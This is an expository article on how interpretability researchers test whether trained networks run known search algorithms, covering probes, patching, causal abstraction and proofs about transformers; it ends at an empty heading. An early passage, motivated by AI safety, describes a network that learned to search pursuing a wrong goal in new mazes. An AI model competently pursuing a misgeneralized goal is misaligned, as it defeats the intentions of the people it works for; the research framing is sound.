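# Comparing the internal computation of neural networks with known search algorithms

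## The search algorithms, the networks and the tools used to compare them

A search algorithm is a procedure for finding a route, a plan or a good move by working through possibilities in a definite order. Computer scientists have written dozens of them and specified exactly what each one stores and does at every step. To make a neural network, researchers choose its general structure and provide examples, and an automatic training procedure adjusts the network's numbers, often millions of them, until its answers are good. Nobody writes down the steps the network follows, so when a trained network solves mazes, finds paths through graphs, finishes levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or plays strong chess, it is an open question whether it is running a known algorithm.

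Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. To find out how a network searches for a path, researchers usually compare its computation with a reference algorithm, which is a known, written-out procedure. Correct answers alone are weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm, because quite different procedures can return the same path.

Part of the interest comes from AI safety, where some accounts of how a system could go wrong assume that it has learned to search through possible actions for ones that achieve a goal. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, the LessWrong forum members tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) distinguish search, which considers possible future steps before settling the next one, from heuristics, which are shortcuts such as a memorised solution to a pattern that recurs across mazes. They acknowledge that there is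 no sharp line between the two, and they expect a network that has learned to search to cope better with unfamiliar mazes. But this ability could also help a network pursue the wrong goal. In a comment under the post, one of its authors imagines a network that learned to head for the top right corner because the exit was always there in its training mazes. In a new maze with the exit elsewhere, a network that searches could still find an efficient route to that corner, while one with fixed rules for familiar layouts might get lost.

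### Three algorithms on one maze

The maze below has nine cells. Lines mark open passages, A is the start and I is the goal. The only route goes through D, E and F.

```
A---B---C
|
D---E---F
|       |
G---H   I
```

Many search algorithms fit the template given in *3.4 A Generic Searching Algorithm*, a section of an online textbook at artint.info. The algorithm keeps a frontier, the set of nodes it has just reached and will expand next. At each step it removes one item from the frontier and checks whether that item is the goal. If not, it adds the item's neighbours to the frontier and repeats. The textbook keeps whole paths on the frontier, but storing, for each cell, the cell from which the search arrived serves the same purpose. The search strategy is determined entirely by which item the algorithm removes first.

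Breadth-first search (BFS) takes the oldest item from the frontier. It processes all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on, so no route has fewer steps than the first one it finds. It can need a lot of memory because, according to artint.info's *3.5 Uninformed Search Strategies*, the frontier can grow exponentially with the length of the path. The table below uses a parallel version, which expands the whole frontier at once.

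Depth-first search (DFS) takes the newest item. It follows one branch to its end, then backs up to the last untried choice. It needs much less memory. According to artint.info, if every node has b onward neighbours and the current path has k steps, at most k(b − 1) other paths are waiting. But DFS can circle forever in a graph with loops unless it skips cells it has already visited, and its answer depends on the order it tries neighbours. The version used here skips visited cells and tries down, right, up and left in that order.

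Dead-end filling works on the whole maze at once and has no frontier. Its state is the set of cells still open. It deletes every cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats this until nothing changes.

| Step | BFS: frontier | DFS: path in hand | Dead-end filling: cells still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | A B C D E F G H I |
| 1 | B, D | A D | A B D E F G I |
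| 2 | C, E, G | A D G | A D E F I |
| 3 | F, H | A D G H | no change |
| 4 | I | A D E | |
| 5 | | A D E F | |
| 6 | | A D E F I | |

BFS, DFS and dead-end filling all find the same route. BFS visits every cell in the process. DFS takes two unnecessary steps, to G and H, and never visits B or C. Dead-end filling has isolated the route by the second round, when BFS is halfway to the goal and DFS is in the wrong corridor.

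Opening the wall between E and H gives the maze a loop. BFS still returns the four-step route. DFS, with the same order of preference, now takes six steps: A, D, G, H, E, F, I. Dead-end filling removes C and then B, and stops with seven cells open because no cell on the loop is a dead end. In a maze without loops, exactly one path joins any two cells, so comparing final paths could not have distinguished the three algorithms. This limit matters for the work of tilmanr and colleagues, who trained mainly on mazes without loops and list mazes with loops among the tests they planned for later.

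### The other reference algorithms

Bidirectional search runs one search from the start and another from the goal, each with its own frontier, and stops when the frontiers meet. In the original maze, the forward frontier after two steps is C, E and G and the backward frontier is E, so the path goes through E. artint.info's *3.8 Search Refinements* estimates that searching from both ends reduces the work from about bᵏ to about 2bᵏᐟ², where b is the number of neighbours to expand at each node and k is the number of steps to the goal. With b = 3 and k = 10, that is a reduction from 59,049 to 486.

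A* (pronounced "A star") computes f = cost so far + h for each path on the frontier, where h is an estimate of the remaining cost, and expands the path with the lowest f. artint.info's *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search* gives the conditions under which the first route A* returns is a cheapest one, mainly that h never overestimates the remaining cost. A common h for grids is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. This h doesn't help in the nine-cell maze, because every cell gets f = 4 and the order of expansion depends entirely on how A* breaks ties. It expands cells in the same order as BFS if it takes the oldest item first, and in the same order as DFS if it takes the newest first, so a researcher couldn't use this maze alone to tell A* from either.

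Value iteration keeps a number for every state, an estimate of how much reward an agent can collect from there, and updates all the numbers in repeated sweeps. The rule, from artint.info's *12.5 Decision Processes*, is

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s,a) · Vₖ(s′) ]

where R(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that entering cell I earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, that moves always succeed, that γ is 0.9 and that all values start at zero. After one sweep F has the value 1 and every other cell has 0. The second sweep gives E 0.9, the third gives D 0.81, and the fourth gives A and G 0.729. An agent at A then has only to step towards the neighbour with the highest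 value.

After k sweeps of value iteration, the cells with a value above zero are exactly those that a BFS from the goal would have reached in k steps, leaving aside the goal itself. Activity that spreads outward from the goal one square at a time therefore fits both algorithms. Telling them apart requires looking at the cells' numerical values, or at problems that BFS does not handle, with rewards of different sizes or moves that sometimes fail. In the textbook's grid example, a move goes the intended way 70% of the time, and the cell to the left of a +10 reward gets 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3 on the second sweep. Value iteration also has an asynchronous variant that updates one state at a time in any order, so the name does not specify a single sequence of steps.

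Repeated doubling determines only whether a route exists. Its state is a table with an entry for every pair of nodes. At first the entry R₀(i,j) is true if i and j are neighbours or the same node. The update makes Rₜ₊₁(i,j) true if i reaches some midpoint k and k reaches j, meaning that Rₜ(i,k) and Rₜ(k,j) are both true. *Near-optimal small-depth lower bounds for small distance connectivity* (2015) describes this as repeated squaring of the adjacency matrix, the table of which nodes are neighbours. After t rounds the table covers all routes of up to 2ᵗ steps. In the maze, A reaches E and E reaches I after one round, so A reaches I after two, where BFS needed four steps. A route of a thousand steps takes ten rounds. However, the table has n² entries for n nodes, and recovering the path takes extra work.

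Game-playing programs use tree search because the graph of positions is too large to store. The algorithm expands possible move sequences from the current position, evaluates the positions it reaches, and passes the evaluations back to the first move. In a two-player game, it passes back the best value for whichever side is to move at each position. The trees grow fast. Chess has a branching factor of about 35 (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021, *Monte Carlo Tree Search*), so there are around 43,000 possible sequences of three moves.

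Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) searches most heavily the parts of the tree that look promising so far. For each move in its tree, it stores how often it has tried the move, N(s,a), and the average result, Q(s,a). *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) divides each iteration into four phases. Selection moves down from the root to a part of the tree worth searching further. Expansion can add a new position there. Simulation estimates the value of that position, classically by playing random moves to the end of the game. Backpropagation (unrelated to the training method of the same name) carries the estimate back up the path and updates the averages. The standard selection rule, UCT, picks the move with the highest Q(s,a) + C√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)), where N(s) counts visits to the position and C is a constant. The second term raises the score of moves that the search has seldom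 tried. When the search ends, the version that Świechowski and colleagues describe plays the move with the best average. To test whether a chess network runs MCTS, one would therefore look for something like visit counts and averages that change over successive iterations, since good move choice would be weak evidence.

### The networks

A network's hidden state is the set of numbers it holds between input and output, at a given layer or step. If the network runs a reference algorithm, its hidden state must contain the algorithm's state, such as a frontier or a table of values, in some form. These comparisons most often involve three types of network, which arrange their hidden states differently.

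A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, works on a sequence of tokens. In the maze experiments of tilmanr and colleagues, most tokens are cell coordinates. The network receives a list of connected pairs of cells, then the start and the goal, and writes out the path one cell at a time. It receives no image of the maze, and a wall is represented only by a pair missing from the list. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) defines the layers precisely. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer adds to. In the attention part of a layer, each token's vector yields a query, a key and a value. The match between token i's query and token j's key sets how much weight i gives to j, and i receives the weighted sum of the values. A feedforward part then transforms each token's vector separately, so only attention moves information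 between tokens.

A network usually has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in a single pass. If each layer carried out one step of BFS, a network with six layers could not search seven steps ahead. tilmanr and colleagues conclude that a model with fewer than N layers must handle several steps at once to solve an N-step maze. Doubling is one way to do this. Merrill and Sabharwal study transformers that repeat a block of middle layers. The number of repetitions grows as the logarithm of the input length, the same rate at which the number of rounds needed for doubling grows. A transformer that writes its answer token by token can also spread the work over many passes, since it makes a fresh pass for each token.

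A recurrent convolutional network keeps a grid of vectors, one for each square of the maze image. At every step it applies the same small filters everywhere, computing each square's new vector from the old vectors of that square and the squares around it. The experimenter can run it for as many steps as the maze requires. The grid helps with interpretability because one can draw the hidden state as a map and watch it change. However, information can move only as far per step as the filters reach, so a front that advances one square at a time may result from the architecture and be only weak evidence that the network has learned BFS.

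Graph networks do the same on an arbitrary graph. Each node has a vector. In each round, every node receives a message from each neighbour, computed from that neighbour's vector. It combines the messages by taking their sum, average or maximum, and uses the result to update its own vector. After k rounds, a node's vector can depend only on nodes within k edges of it. A round that takes the maximum over neighbours closely resembles a sweep of value iteration, so these networks are a natural choice for building in the algorithm deliberately.

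### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's hidden state. To look for BFS, researchers could run the network on several thousand mazes and save the hidden state at some layer. They would then run BFS on the same mazes, label each cell as in or out of the frontier after two steps, and train the probe to predict those labels. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the hidden numbers and compare it with a threshold. High accuracy on mazes not used in training means that the hidden state contains the frontier in an easily readable form.

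Even if a probe can recover a quantity from a network's hidden state, the network may not use that quantity. It may be a by-product, or it may be simple enough for the probe to compute from a copy of the maze in the hidden state. Training the same probe on the raw input, or on the hidden state of an untrained network, gives a baseline for the second possibility. tilmanr and colleagues propose a linear probe for whether a cell lies on the future path. Success would be evidence that the network works out its route before writing it, but would not show whether it uses BFS, DFS or dead-end filling, since all three arrive at that path. Probing for the frontier after two steps would better distinguish between these algorithms.

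Ablation tests whether a part of the network matters. The experimenter replaces the part's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how far performance falls. A large fall means that the rest of the network depends on the part, but it does not show what the part computes. Setting the output to zero can also lower performance because it puts the network in a state that never arises in normal use, so averages are preferred. A small fall does not show that the part is unused, since another part may do the same job or take it over.

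In activation patching, the experimenter replaces part of the network's hidden state with the corresponding part from another run and observes the output. Suppose the nine-cell maze has its goal at I in one run, where the correct first move is down, and at C in another, where the correct first move is right. The experimenter copies one piece of the hidden state from the run with the goal at C into the run with the goal at I. If the first move changes from down to right, that piece carries something about the goal that the later computation depends on, which a probe cannot establish. The piece might hold the location of the goal or the finished decision to go right. Patching it into a maze where the route to C begins with a different move would distinguish the two. Like ablation, patching may create a state the network never produces by itself. In a much stricter test, called an interchange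 intervention, the experimenter also makes the same swap inside the reference algorithm and requires the two outputs to agree.

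## What it means for a network to implement a search algorithm

A claim that a network "implements BFS" may cover only its answers or every step of its computation, and the evidence needed grows accordingly.

### Grades of match

| What agrees | What the researcher has to show | A rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Network and algorithm return the same paths | Another algorithm with the same output, such as DFS in a maze without loops |
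| Errors | Both fail on the same problems in the same way | Another procedure with the same weakness |
| Intermediate states | A probe finds the algorithm's state in the hidden state, step by step | The network stores that state but does not use it |
| Responses to interventions | The same swap in both changes both outputs alike | Another algorithm that predicts the same outputs for those swaps, or a faulty matching of parts |
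| Rule in the weights | The weights carry out the algorithm's update on every input | Another algorithm that is identical at this level of detail |

Researchers can learn more from a network's errors than from its correct answers. BFS makes no mistakes if it runs to completion, but a BFS that stops after six steps misses every goal seven or more steps away. In the nine-cell maze with a loop, dead-end filling left seven cells open, and a network that marks exactly those seven has reproduced an error that neither BFS nor DFS makes.

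A rule in the weights is the strongest finding because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network in which two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when x₁ equals x₂, so the pair tests for equality, and anyone can see this from the weights without running an experiment. Training rarely produces weights that are this easy to read. It tends to spread each piece of information over many units that also carry other information, so most of the evidence about trained networks comes from the middle rows of the table.

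The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a coarser distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. BFS and repeated doubling are weakly equivalent when the task is to decide whether a route exists, but they are not strongly equivalent, since doubling needs far fewer steps on long routes.

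### When two procedures count as the same algorithm

Strong equivalence assumes that the question of whether two procedures are the same algorithm has a definite answer. *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise definition captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

Mathematicians call at least three methods for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers the Euclidean algorithm, although their intermediate states and number of steps differ. The usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder, so from 48 and 18 it goes to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, and returns 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it also passes through 30 and 18. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away,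 so this version goes straight to 18 and 6.

Whether two algorithms count as different also depends on the level of description. On a Turing machine (a very simple theoretical computer) that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions can become the same program. Describing a network neuron by neuron could likewise erase a difference between two search algorithms, or introduce irrelevant differences.

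Blass and colleagues also point out that whether two programs are the same algorithm depends on the purpose. Two programs that differ only in memory use may count as one algorithm on a large computer and as two on a phone. Similarly, one version of BFS removes one node at a time and another expands the whole frontier at once. Both find equally short paths, so they count as one algorithm for predicting path length, but they are very different for predicting how many layers a transformer needs.

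Finally, small changes can add up to a different algorithm. The sorting method quicksort begins by choosing an element around which to divide the list, and one variant uses the median of three elements. Using five instead hardly seems to make a new algorithm, but if the number grows to include the whole list, finding the median is about as hard as sorting. A similar series of changes connects BFS with A*. If A*'s estimate h is multiplied by a weight w, then on a grid with equal step costs, w = 0 gives the expansion order of BFS (if ties go to the oldest item) and w = 1 gives ordinary A*, with no obvious value of w at which the algorithm stops being BFS.

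One response is to measure how far a network is from an algorithm instead of asking whether it implements it. In *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2026), the distance between two programs depends on the rules needed to rewrite one into the other. Every rule must preserve what any program computes, and a chain of rewrites is scored by the complexity of its most complex rule. Doubrovinski proves that, for any computable function, the distances between programs that compute it have no upper limit. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate these distances even roughly. The distance also applies only to programs with identical outputs, which rules out any network that sometimes gets a maze wrong. These limits make it of no practical help in deciding how close a trained network is to BFS.

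The claim that a network implements breadth-first search is incomplete until its author specifies which of the algorithm's variables it refers to and what counts as a step. Once both are specified, the claim could turn out to be false, so an experiment can test it.

### Where breadth-first search and value iteration part

BFS and value iteration show why the choice of variables matters. With one goal, as in the nine-cell maze, value iteration reaches cells in the same order as BFS. A cell d steps from the goal gets the value γᵈ⁻¹ on sweep d and keeps it, because longer routes give smaller values. The value therefore determines the distance, d = 1 + log V / log γ, and a probe that decodes either one from a hidden state has in effect decoded the other.

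A second goal separates them. Suppose five cells form a corridor:

```
A---x---p---q---B
```

Entering A gives a reward of 1, and entering B gives a reward of 2. Either one ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The table compares value iteration with a BFS that starts from both goals at once.

| Sweep or step | Value of x | Value of p | Value of q | Cells BFS has reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
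| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | x, q |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | x, p, q |
| 3 | 1.62 | 1.8 | 2 | no change |

In value iteration, cell x gets the value 1 on the first sweep because A is next to it. The reward at B is three steps away, so it reaches x on the third sweep, discounted to 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62. This replaces the value of 1, and the best move from x changes from left to right. BFS records on its first step that x is one move from a goal. It never revises a visited node, and this distance remains correct.

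The revision depends on the size of the rewards. If B were worth 1.2, it would be worth only 0.972 at x, and no cell would revise its value. To see a revision here, a researcher has to make B worth more than 1/0.81, or about 1.23.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Being able to read a value from a hidden state doesn't show that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a procedure for testing whether it does. The researcher first writes the reference algorithm as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. For parallel BFS, the variables would be the edges, the start, the visited set and frontier after each step, and the answer. The researcher then pairs each variable with a part of the network, which is called an alignment, and tests the pairing by making matched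 swaps in the model and the network.

Geiger and colleagues' introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the sum at a location L₁, and then adds the third. The test is to run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the contents of L₁ with what the network stored there for (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. To show why a probe would not be enough, they construct a small network in which a probe can read information that has no effect on the output.

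Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give the formal version. For any model M, whether network or algorithm, with a base input b, a source input s and a variable V, the interchange intervention is

IntInv(M, b, s, V) = the output of M on b, with V fixed at the value it takes on s

Let H be the algorithm, N the network, X an intermediate variable of H, and Π(X) the part of the network aligned with it. Let κ turn the network's output scores into an answer, usually by taking the highest. Considering X alone, H is a causal abstraction of N if

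IntInv(H, b, s, X) = κ( IntInv(N, b, s, Π(X)) ) for every pair of inputs b and s

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds:

IIA = (number of ordered pairs (b, s) where the two sides agree) / (number of inputs)²

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the definition to whole algorithms, where an experiment may swap several variables at once, each from a different source. Under its general condition, intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. The paper also notes that if base and source are always the same input, the accuracy reduces to agreement on answers. The weakest grade of match is therefore a special case of this test that omits all the informative pairs.

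A network can have perfect answers and still fail. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network for the logical operation AND, whose output is true only if both inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. It is right on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. Take (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, and swap h₁. The algorithm now has "true" in both places and returns "true". The network has 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, which is below the threshold, so it returns "false". Each hidden number contains a trace of the other input, and the network depends on those traces. Of the 32 possible swaps (16 pairs for each hidden number), six fail, an accuracy of 81.25%. A single training update aimed at one failed swap raised the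 figure to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

### A worked test on a small graph

Suppose a network receives a graph and must output which of two nodes, c or d, is reachable from s. The proposed algorithm is breadth-first search (BFS), and the variable to swap is the frontier after one step.

| Run | Edges | Frontier after one step | BFS's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | s–a, a–c, b–d | a | c |
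| Source | s–b, a–d, b–c | b | c |
| Base with the source's frontier | s–a, a–c, b–d | b | d |

Both ordinary runs end at c. When the source's frontier replaces the one in the base run, BFS continues from b along the base graph's edges and reaches d. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls such an expected output the counterfactual label. If the aligned part of the network works as a frontier, the network should also answer d after the corresponding swap.

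A network might instead have already computed its answer by this point and only be carrying it forward. The swap would then replace one c with another, and the network would still answer c. It would fail the test, although a probe might well find the frontier in the same place. The two graphs make four ordered pairs, and the network would pass only on the two in which base and source are the same graph, so its accuracy would be 50%.

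The test's usefulness depends largely on the choice of graphs. Suppose the source had the edges s–b, b–d and a–c, so that its answer was d. BFS would still predict d after the swap, but the network that carries its answer forward would also output d and pass. A random sample of pairs may contain many like this, and a high average score could come mostly from them. In the most useful pairs, the predicted answer differs from both the base's answer and the source's.

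A network that passes this test could be running depth-first search instead of BFS. In both graphs s has only one neighbour, so after one step a depth-first search also holds a single node, and the same swap would send it to d. The test can separate the two algorithms only if s has at least two neighbours, all of which belong in BFS's frontier while DFS has picked one. A network that fails could still be running BFS. If the researcher's chosen location contains the edges as well as the frontier, the swap copies over the source's whole graph and the network correctly answers c. A negative result counts against the algorithm only after a reasonable search for other alignments.

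Swaps can also distinguish algorithms that look identical in ordinary runs. In a maze with one goal, BFS and value iteration hold the same information throughout. Suppose a cell y is far from the goal in the base maze but two steps from it in the source maze. After two sweeps, its value is 0 in the base run and 0.9 in the source run. If we copy the 0.9 into the base run, value iteration recomputes y from its neighbours on the next sweep. Those neighbours are all still at 0, so y returns to 0 while they rise to 0.81. In BFS, the corresponding swap marks y as visited, and y stays marked because BFS has no rule for removing the mark.

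### How a false alignment can pass

In a trained network, the frontier would probably not occupy its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both "same" or both "different". No group of its neurons matched the variables of the obvious algorithm. The match appeared only after a rotation of the layer, which replaces individual neurons with weighted combinations of them. Researchers usually find the rotation by distributed alignment search, which trains the alignment to make the swaps succeed. But if the alignment is flexible enough, this training may create a variable that the network did not already have.

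*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the alignment may be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, given four further assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, every layer must preserve all the information in the input, every output must be obtainable from some state of each layer, and the network must be large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit in the right order. The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. A layer that preserves the whole graph contains enough information to work out BFS's frontier, DFS's path, or any other quantity computed from the graph. The alignment can do that calculation itself and then choose a hidden state that leads to the required output.

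Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical danger. One task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With a powerful non-linear alignment, a simple algorithm for the task reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size, with random weights. Linear alignments came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. If a test of a maze network gives BFS a high score, running the same test on an untrained copy shows how much of that score the alignment can produce by itself.

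The general proof no longer applies when researchers use only linear alignments, but false matches can still occur. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with a thought experiment in which they add a neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If researchers align gender with the diagonal between these two directions, swapping the gender value along that diagonal changes "is" to "are", even though the model does not use gender to choose the verb. They call this diagonal a parasite feature because it combines a direction that separates the inputs with one that controls the output.

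Sutter and colleagues also found a case that a researcher could easily mistake for a real mechanism. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and a natural hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a one. If so, swapping "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone did not produce a good alignment. A slightly more flexible linear map did, but in the plane it found, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the perpendicular one. In a genuine case they used for comparison, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produced its output. Removing the plane from the hidden state lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needed the plane, unless another part compensated for its removal.

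The same could happen with search. The activation along one direction in a network might differ depending on whether a or b is in the frontier, and an unrelated direction might push the answer towards d. An alignment that combines the two directions would pass the worked test above. An easy safeguard is to remove the supposed frontier and check whether the network can still find paths.

### Partial matches

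An algorithm rarely describes a complex network with perfect accuracy, and a figure such as 70% is hard to interpret. The network might run the algorithm on most inputs, or it might do something else that often gives the same result. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, suggest using different algorithms to describe the network on different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. The three numbers were still separate in the first four layers, and only the total was left by layer 11. In between, no single choice of which two numbers the network had already added fit all inputs, though the first two fit best of the pairs.

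The hypothesis that the hidden state determines the final total scored perfectly in every layer, but it doesn't explain how the network adds. It resembles the network in the worked example that carries its answer forward. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both the interchange intervention accuracy of each explanation and what they call its strength, the share of inputs to which it assigns some real intermediate step. In a second task with 64 logical expressions, when the researchers required perfect accuracy, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they accepted 80% accuracy, the single algorithms also covered all the inputs, so combining them did not increase coverage.

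For search, this would allow the claim that a network runs BFS on some graphs and uses a memorised shortcut on others. But the method assigns inputs to algorithms after seeing which swaps succeed, so the resulting division describes where each account fits without explaining why. The division would be much more convincing if it followed a rule that someone could state in advance, such as that the network uses BFS when the goal is within six steps.

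### The reply from generalisation

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof about unrestricted alignments and keep causal abstraction as their definition of implementation. They argue that a researcher can use even a contrived alignment to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. But they give up the idea that every true claim of implementation explains something. People usually want to know what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after more training, and an alignment that has nothing to do with how the network works is unlikely to help.

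They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the ability should extend to arrows that point up or down, provided that the child can tell the arrows apart. If it does not, the explanation was too broad. In the same way, a researcher could fit an alignment for BFS on graphs with ten nodes, freeze it, and test it by making the swaps in graphs with twenty nodes or with more loops. A false alignment could still fail this test, because the proof by Sutter, Minder and colleagues guarantees only that a perfect alignment exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

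It is less clear how well this reply works in practice. Geiger and colleagues emphasise that the contrived alignments were hard to find. That is true of one algorithm in the experiments, which stayed at about 50% with every type of alignment, but others reached nearly perfect scores even in layers where linear alignments had failed. The parasite features also passed on held-out examples of the task they came from, so the new problems have to differ in some way that matters to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues do not offer a general rule for which alignments to allow, and they expect the right restrictions to vary between types of system and task.

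A full interchange test of BFS would have to cover the frontier and the visited set at every step, separately and together, under one alignment. Even five nodes allow ten possible edges, which gives 1,024 graphs and over a million ordered pairs of graphs for each variable, so researchers would have to sample. Narrower interventions on searching networks include transplanting latent states between runs and steering the plans of Sokoban networks. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) is a useful model for a broader test, although it concerns hidden Markov processes, in which a system moves at random between states that an observer cannot see directly. Because the experimenter knows the true process exactly, the benchmark can check whether states found in a transformer follow one another as they should on new data. It then checks whether intervening on those states has the predicted effect, and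 it compares the trained transformer with an untrained one.

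## Proofs that transformers can represent and learn search

A mathematical proof can cover every graph up to a given size, which no set of experiments can do, but it applies only to networks that meet its assumptions. Theorems about search in transformers come in two kinds. An expressiveness theorem states that some setting of the weights carries out the search, and researchers usually prove it by writing those weights down. A learnability theorem states that training produces such weights.

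Merrill and Sabharwal proved by construction that a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can decide in a single pass whether a route exists between two nodes, where n is the size of the input. Forty layers are therefore enough up to n = 2,048. Under common conjectures in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every size, so a transformer of fixed depth needs several passes on large graphs. Between passes, it can either write a word or feed a hidden state, called a continuous thought, back in as its next input.

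### Breadth-first search in two layers

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-layer transformer that identifies which of two candidate nodes can be reached from a start node in a directed graph. It needs only about as many continuous thoughts as the graph's diameter, which is the length of the shortest path between the two connected nodes that are farthest apart. The prompt lists each edge as a source, a target and an edge marker, followed by the two candidates, exactly one of which is reachable, then a reasoning marker and the start node.

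Every node v has its own vector uᵥ, of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. After c steps, the continuous thought is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ uᵥ, summed over all nodes v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes reachable from the start within c steps and |V_c| is their number. Zhu and colleagues call this sum a superposition. In the nine-cell maze, t₀ is the vector for A, t₁ is the sum of the vectors for A, B and D divided by √3, and t₂ gives A, B, C, D, E and G a weight of 1/√6 each.

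The network produces each new thought in three stages:

1. The first layer copies the source and target of every edge onto that edge's marker.
2. In the second layer, one attention head compares the current thought with the source stored at each edge marker. The match is positive only if the thought contains that source, and the head adds the targets of the matching edges to the thought.
3. The feedforward part deletes nodes whose weight is below a threshold and makes the remaining weights equal. It has to do this because attention gives every edge a little weight, and because a node with several incoming edges receives more than a node with one.

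To get an answer, the experimenter appends an answer marker. The first layer copies the last thought onto this marker and the two candidates onto the reasoning marker. The second layer adds the last thought and the candidates together, and the model outputs the reachable candidate because it is the only node that appears in both.

The theorem holds for any directed graph up to a fixed size if the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter. It assumes one token per node, hidden vectors whose width grows with the vocabulary, and a hard threshold in the feedforward part, where ordinary transformers use smoother functions.

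Zhu and colleagues describe the procedure as parallel BFS. Strictly, each thought holds BFS's visited set, not its frontier, and every step expands the old nodes again along with the new ones. One could recover the frontier by taking the nodes that are in the latest thought but not the previous one. The construction also doesn't record which node each new node was reached from, so it identifies the reachable candidate without finding a path to it.

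### Thoughts against written steps

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier result by Merrill and Sabharwal, in which a constant-depth transformer solves the same problem with O(n²) written steps (at most a constant multiple of n² for n nodes). This was the best result Zhu and colleagues knew of, but it is only an upper bound. They did not prove a lower bound for written reasoning and left open whether fewer steps would be enough.

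In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the length of written reasoning for transformers in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. For some graphs, the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to |E| log |V|, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of nodes. This is roughly the length of the input when each node is written in binary. A written BFS achieves this bound. But the heads in Zhu and colleagues' construction spread their attention over many positions, so the two results together do not prove that continuous thoughts need fewer steps.

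A more recent construction has also made the n² figure out of date. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, show that a two-layer transformer can write out a DFS one move at a time. DFS enters each node at most once and backs out of it at most once, so it makes at most 2(n − 1) moves. On a binary tree with 1,023 nodes and edges that lead away from the root, continuous thoughts need about ten steps, written DFS needs up to 2,044, and n² is over a million. This reduces the advantage of continuous thoughts from a factor of 100,000 to about 200, and on a simple chain it disappears. Comparing step counts also favours continuous thoughts, because each one holds a number for every node, while a written token names only one node.

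### What training on a single path produces

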